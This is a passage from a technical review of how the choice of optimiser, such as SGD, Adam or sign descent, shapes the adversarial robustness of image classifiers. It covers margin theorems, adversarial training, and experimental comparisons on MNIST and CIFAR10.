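How researchers choose the learning rate can greatly affect measured robustness. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on unperturbed images can differ widely in robustness, so choosing the learning rate by ordinary accuracy may leave robustness partly to chance. For example, Ma, Pan and Farahmand measured 7% accuracy for RMSProp on MNIST under an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1. Khoury, who chose the settings for robustness, measured 22% under a perturbation of 0.2. The networks and attacks also differed, but this gap is larger than most of the gaps between optimisers.

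The seven-dataset study's main results don't include weight decay, although many practical training runs use it. Weight decay might remove part of the difference in robustness between SGD and Adam, because it also shrinks weights that respond only to patterns absent from the training data. Under SGD, it acts as a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, while in AdamW it is linked to a bound on their ℓ∞ norm.

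Unequal training loss can distort the results of attacks as well as the Lipschitz constants. If a network's scores are very large, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the image can become so small that it is rounded to zero. Attacks that follow this gradient then fail, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Using several kinds of attack, as both studies did, reduces this risk. Khoury's ℓ2 attacks on MNIST also included step sizes as large as 10⁹, presumably so that they could still change the image when gradients were tiny.

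Measured robustness also depends on the length of training. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes residual networks and transformers, all trained with Adam, that become robust only late in training. Its residual networks have no batch normalisation, because Humayun and colleagues found in 2024 that batch normalisation undoes this delayed gain. The gain accompanies a change in the network's structure near the data, and they also found that weight decay delays this change. If networks trained with two optimisers become robust at different times, their ranking can depend on when training stops.

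The margin theorems require the sum of the step sizes to grow without limit, and none of these training runs comes close to the limits they describe. Ma, Pan and Farahmand cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 150, so the step sizes in the second half of training add up to only about 5% of the total. Even sign descent could hardly change the direction of the weights during that time.

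Small batches are another obstacle because they can change which margin Adam favours, even in a linear classifier. The optimisers reached different solutions with similar accuracy, so the measured gap may still reflect an implicit bias in the broad sense. But it is not evidence that Adam's networks are fragile because they have a large ℓ∞-margin, since neither study of adversarial attacks reports that margin.

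### A controlled comparison

To isolate the optimiser's effect, an experiment should use the same architecture, initial weights, data augmentation and sequence of batches for every optimiser. It should start without batch normalisation and weight decay, then add each of them separately. Several other choices would make the results easier to interpret:

- Report robustness at every learning rate tried, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on how the rate was chosen.
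- Compare networks at the same training loss and with similar accuracy on unperturbed images, at several points during training.
- Estimate the smallest successful perturbation for each image in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, with attacks that do not depend on the scale of the scores.
- Record the ℓ2-margin and the ℓ∞-margin alongside robustness.

Varying Adam's stability constant ε tests more directly whether dividing by √v makes the networks less robust. If we raise ε and increase the learning rate in proportion, Adam gradually turns into gradient descent with momentum. If the division is responsible, the robustness gap between SGD and Adam should close as ε grows well above the typical size of the gradients.

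Rotating the images would test whether the choice of coordinates affects robustness. In a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights, a rotation can change the expected ℓ2 robustness under Adam but not under SGD. Any change must come from Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update.

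## Whether the optimiser still matters under adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the version that raises the loss most among all perturbations of size at most r. This can make the result depend less on the optimiser, but it removes the dependence completely only in special cases. With the squared loss and ℓ2 perturbations, a linear model has a single best solution for nearly every r. A linear classifier on separable data has no such solution when r is small, so the classifier that training reaches still depends on the optimiser. We know of no theorem on which one Adam reaches.

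### The training objective

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has a simple effect. It lowers each score by r‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, as in the formula for the robust radius. With the exponential loss, adversarial training therefore minimises

Σᵢ exp(−(yᵢ w·xᵢ − r‖w‖*))

The subtracted term is r‖w‖∞ for ℓ1 perturbations, r‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 perturbations and r‖w‖₁ for ℓ∞ perturbations.

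Let R be the largest perturbation size r at which some linear classifier can still classify every perturbed training point correctly. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) showed that the adversarial training loss has no finite minimiser when r is below R, because scaling up any classifier with a robust radius above r sends the loss to zero. When r is above R, a finite minimiser exists, and ordinary training with an explicit penalty on ‖w‖* would find the same one.

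For perturbation norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, such as ℓ2, the finite minimiser is unique, so any optimiser that converges to a minimum must find it. Under ℓ∞ perturbations there can be more than one minimiser. For example, two identical features can share a positive weight in any proportion without changing the loss. But implicit bias matters most when r is below R, because many quite different classifiers can then bring the loss to zero.

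### Gradient descent on separable data

With ℓ2 perturbations and r below R, Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2-margin, just as in ordinary training. Dividing the reduced score by ‖w‖₂ shows why:

(yᵢ w·xᵢ − r‖w‖₂) / ‖w‖₂ = yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖₂ − r

The perturbation lowers every classifier's ℓ2-margin by the same amount, so the ranking of classifiers stays the same.

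Adversarial training can reach this direction much faster, though. After T steps, its error in direction is about 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. It is faster because the weights grow longer while the part of them at right angles to the best direction stays bounded, so they point closer to that direction. Suppose there is a single training example, R is 1 and gradient flow runs for a million units of time. The weights reach a length of about 14 in ordinary training and about 460 in adversarial training with r = 0.99, because they have to grow much more to lower the adversarial loss.

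To get the faster rate, r must be chosen for the planned number of steps, T, so that R − r shrinks roughly like 1/√T, which means knowing R fairly precisely. With a fixed r, the error still shrinks only like 1/log T, although with a better constant. Normalised gradient descent achieves a similar speed without any perturbations.

In a test with four training points, Li and colleagues set r to 0.95R and ran 25,000 steps. Adversarial training lowered the loss on the unperturbed points much faster than ordinary training, even with a learning rate ten times smaller. It also lowered the unperturbed loss faster in small networks trained to tell the digits 2 and 9 apart, although the advantage shrank as the networks got wider.

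Other perturbation norms change the limit. Gradient descent then maximises

minᵢ (yᵢ w·xᵢ − r‖w‖*) / ‖w‖₂

This is equivalent to minimising ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖* while giving every training example a score of at least 1, where λ grows with r. The solution therefore depends on both the optimiser's norm and the dual of the perturbation norm, and the dual norm has more influence as r increases.

### Least squares has a single solution

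Khoury analysed adversarial training of a linear model with the squared loss. If eᵢ is the error w·xᵢ − yᵢ, the worst perturbation increases its size to |eᵢ| + r‖w‖*, so the objective is

½ Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + r‖w‖*)²

For ℓ2 perturbations, Khoury proved that the adversarial training loss has a unique minimiser for every positive r except possibly one, and that the minimiser is always a linear combination of the training inputs. In ordinary training, gradient descent never changes the part of the weights orthogonal to the inputs, so the solution depends on the starting point. Here that part adds to ‖w‖₂ and so raises the loss, which means the starting point stops mattering too.

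The exceptional value of r exists only if the model can fit the labels exactly. Let ŵ be the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, and set r = 1/‖ŵ‖₂. At the weights w = sŵ, with s between 0 and 1, every error has size 1 − s and r‖w‖₂ equals s. The two terms add up to 1 for every s, so the loss is constant on the segment from zero to ŵ. If the minimum lies on this segment, it is not unique.

Ordinary training takes Adam to a fragile classifier in the problem of Wilson and colleagues, but adversarial training could make it much more robust. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, Khoury's condition implies that ŵ, the solution gradient descent finds in ordinary training, is the adversarial minimiser for every r up to about 0.82. If Adam reached ŵ, the ℓ2 radius of its classifier on new positive inputs would rise from 0.185 to about 1.

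Adam would have to converge for this to happen, but with a constant step size it may keep oscillating around the minimum. A small r can also take a long time to have its full effect. Once the model fits all n labels exactly, the loss is nr²‖w‖₂²/2, so gradient descent shrinks the part of the weights orthogonal to the inputs at a rate of nr². With 100 examples, r = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent takes about 100,000 steps to shrink this part to 37% of its original size.

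The result doesn't apply to separable data with the logistic or exponential loss. Those losses have no finite minimiser when r is below R, so there is no single best solution for all optimisers to find. Khoury also thinks a unique solution is unlikely for ℓ∞ perturbations, even with the squared loss.

### When the optimiser's norm and the perturbation norm differ

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, extended the result for gradient descent to steepest descent in any of the norms used here. They assume the exponential loss, infinitely small steps and separable data with r no larger than R. The limit maximises the same expression as before, with the optimiser's norm in place of ‖w‖₂:

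minᵢ (yᵢ w·xᵢ − r‖w‖*) / ‖w‖

For sign descent, the norm in the denominator is ‖w‖∞. This is also the dual norm for ℓ1 perturbations, so sign-like methods suit these perturbations. When the norms match, adversarial training with r below R only subtracts r from every margin and leaves the set of best classifiers unchanged.

A mismatch can leave sign descent with a poor classifier. Take the earlier training example in 101 dimensions, which has one coordinate equal to 1 and a hundred equal to 0.1. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, R is 1, since a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate withstands any smaller perturbation. We can use the theorem to calculate the ℓ∞ radius that each method reaches:

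| r in training | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.182 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.244 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.529 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A unit of weight on a weak coordinate adds 0.1 to the score, and the perturbation subtracts r. When r is below 0.1, sign descent keeps every weak weight at full size, because each still adds to the margin without increasing the ℓ∞ norm. Gradient descent gradually reduces the weak weights as r approaches 0.1. When r is above 0.1, all three methods drop the weak weights and find the same classifier.

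In this example, the optimiser stops mattering once the perturbation size r reaches a tenth of R, the largest perturbation the data allow. In general, Tsilivis and colleagues prove only that the solutions for different norms coincide at r = R.

### What the mismatch does to accuracy on new inputs

A classifier can withstand every perturbation of the training set and still fail on perturbed new inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues study this gap with a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels. The lower it is, the closer performance on new inputs must be to performance on the training set. If W is the largest allowed size of the weights in the optimiser's norm and m the number of training examples, perturbations add at most

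rW / (2√m) × the largest possible ratio of ‖w‖* to the optimiser's norm

to the complexity. This ratio depends on the number of dimensions d:

| Optimiser | ℓ1 perturbations | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| coordinate descent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| gradient descent | 1 | 1 | √d |
| sign descent | 1 | √d | d |

The table alone doesn't determine which optimiser is best, because W also depends on the norm. If all the weights have the same size, their ℓ1 norm is √d times their ℓ2 norm, which cancels the apparent advantage of coordinate descent over gradient descent under ℓ∞ perturbations.

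That advantage holds when only a few features matter. Suppose only k of the correct classifier's weights are nonzero and each input has about k nonzero features. Without perturbations, the bounds for solutions with a small ℓ1 norm and a small ℓ2 norm are similar. ℓ∞ perturbations add a term proportional to rk to the ℓ1 bound and one proportional to r√(kd) to the ℓ2 bound. With k = 4 and d = 512, that is 4r compared with 45r. If the correct classifier uses all the features but each input has few nonzero ones, the bound is better for a solution with a small ℓ2 norm, even with perturbations. So matching the two norms is not always best for accuracy on new inputs.

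These are upper bounds, but experiments with linear classifiers broadly agreed with them. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent and coordinate descent under ℓ∞ perturbations, measuring how much robust accuracy dropped from the training set to new inputs. When all features mattered and all inputs were dense, the two methods did about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, the drop was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. The bounds predicted a smaller difference in this case.

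Coordinate descent's advantage grew as r rose from zero to R/4. At larger r the advantage eventually disappears, because both methods reach the same classifier at r = R. When the correct classifier was dense and the inputs sparse, coordinate descent had no advantage, as the bound suggests.

How the model represents its weights also matters. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a diagonal linear network, which writes each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v², and trains u and v. Gradient descent on this network favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm, and its advantage was similar to that of coordinate descent. The theorem behind this bias guarantees only that training reaches a KKT point, but Tsilivis and colleagues believe it reaches the global optimum.

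### Experiments with neural networks

The linear theory did not predict which optimiser did better in neural networks. In that theory, sign descent is worst suited to ℓ∞ perturbations. Tsilivis and colleagues compared it with gradient descent under these perturbations, training ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart. The optimiser made little difference in ordinary training. In adversarial training with r = 0.2, both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points more accurate on perturbed test images, averaged over three runs. Gradient descent's robust test accuracy also fell late in training, but sign descent's did not.

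With convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better. Its lead grew with larger perturbations and fewer training examples. Both experiments show that the optimiser can still matter under adversarial training, but the better optimiser changed with the architecture.

Khoury repeated the comparison of five optimisers on MNIST and CIFAR10 with adversarial training against PGD attacks. The scores are again accuracy under attack, averaged over perturbation sizes, with one network per cell:

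| Optimiser | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, ℓ2 | CIFAR10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR10, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Adam | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| RMSProp | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| AdaGrad | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Adversarial training raised every optimiser's scores. On MNIST, it narrowed the gap between the best and worst optimisers under ℓ∞ attack from 0.11 to 0.05. On CIFAR10, the gap stayed at about 0.04 for both kinds of attack, though it became smaller relative to the scores.

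Adam scored slightly below both versions of SGD in every column. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between single networks are weak evidence, and Khoury tried fewer settings than for ordinary training because adversarial training is about ten times slower. Some differences were larger at individual perturbation sizes. On CIFAR10, at an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, the size used in training, SGD with momentum reached 45% accuracy and RMSProp reached 34%.

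### Large steps

The 2019 theorem for ℓ∞ perturbations requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension. Feng and Paudice (2026) removed this condition in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proving that full-batch gradient descent with any constant step size reaches the same limit when r is below R. The distance to the limiting direction shrinks like log log t / log t, and they give a two-example dataset on which it shrinks no faster.

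Large steps can still make training very slow. For any r between 0 and 2 and any large enough number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on r, whatever fixed step size is used. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often. Their dataset resembles the example in 101 dimensions, with one strong coordinate and many weak ones whose values are below r. The best weight on a weak coordinate is zero, but finite steps keep overshooting it, and the many small errors add up.

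The construction needs about 1.6 billion weak coordinates for T = 100. On any fixed dataset with r below R, the adversarial loss still falls like 1/t up to logarithmic factors. The result therefore rules out a rate that holds for all datasets, but it doesn't show that typical training is this slow.

Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of network on CIFAR10 with full-batch gradient descent and the squared loss. In ordinary training, the largest curvature of the loss usually rose to the edge of stability, 2/η, and stayed near it. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then drifted downwards while oscillating. Random perturbations of the inputs did not have this effect. So descriptions of gradient descent at the edge of stability may not apply to adversarial training, even when the optimiser is gradient descent rather than Adam.

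### Could the theorems extend to Adam?

Khoury's least-squares result covers Adam if Adam converges, but none of the classification theorems do. The closest, by Tsilivis and colleagues, includes sign descent with infinitely small steps. Zhang and colleagues proved their result about Adam's margin only for ordinary training.

Part of the proof for sign descent carries over to finite steps. If we redefine γ as the largest possible value of the smallest reduced score divided by ‖w‖∞, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is still at least γ times the adversarial loss. The next part of the proof is harder to carry over because it requires the gradient to change only slightly during a small step.

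With ℓ2 perturbations this is true, because ‖w‖₂ is smooth away from zero. The argument then gives the expected limit for sign descent with shrinking steps, and an extension to Adam with ε = 0 looks plausible. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the gradient jumps whenever a weight crosses zero, because the perturbation on that coordinate changes sign. This causes the same problem for Adam's averages that Gronich and Vardi encountered with ReLU networks. ℓ1 perturbations match sign descent's norm, but the gradient jumps when two weights tie for the largest magnitude, and sign descent tends to produce such ties.

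Most adversarial training uses small batches, so even a full-batch theorem would not cover it. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* shows that batch size can change Adam's limit even without perturbations, so the perturbation norm that suits sign descent may not suit Adam with small batches.
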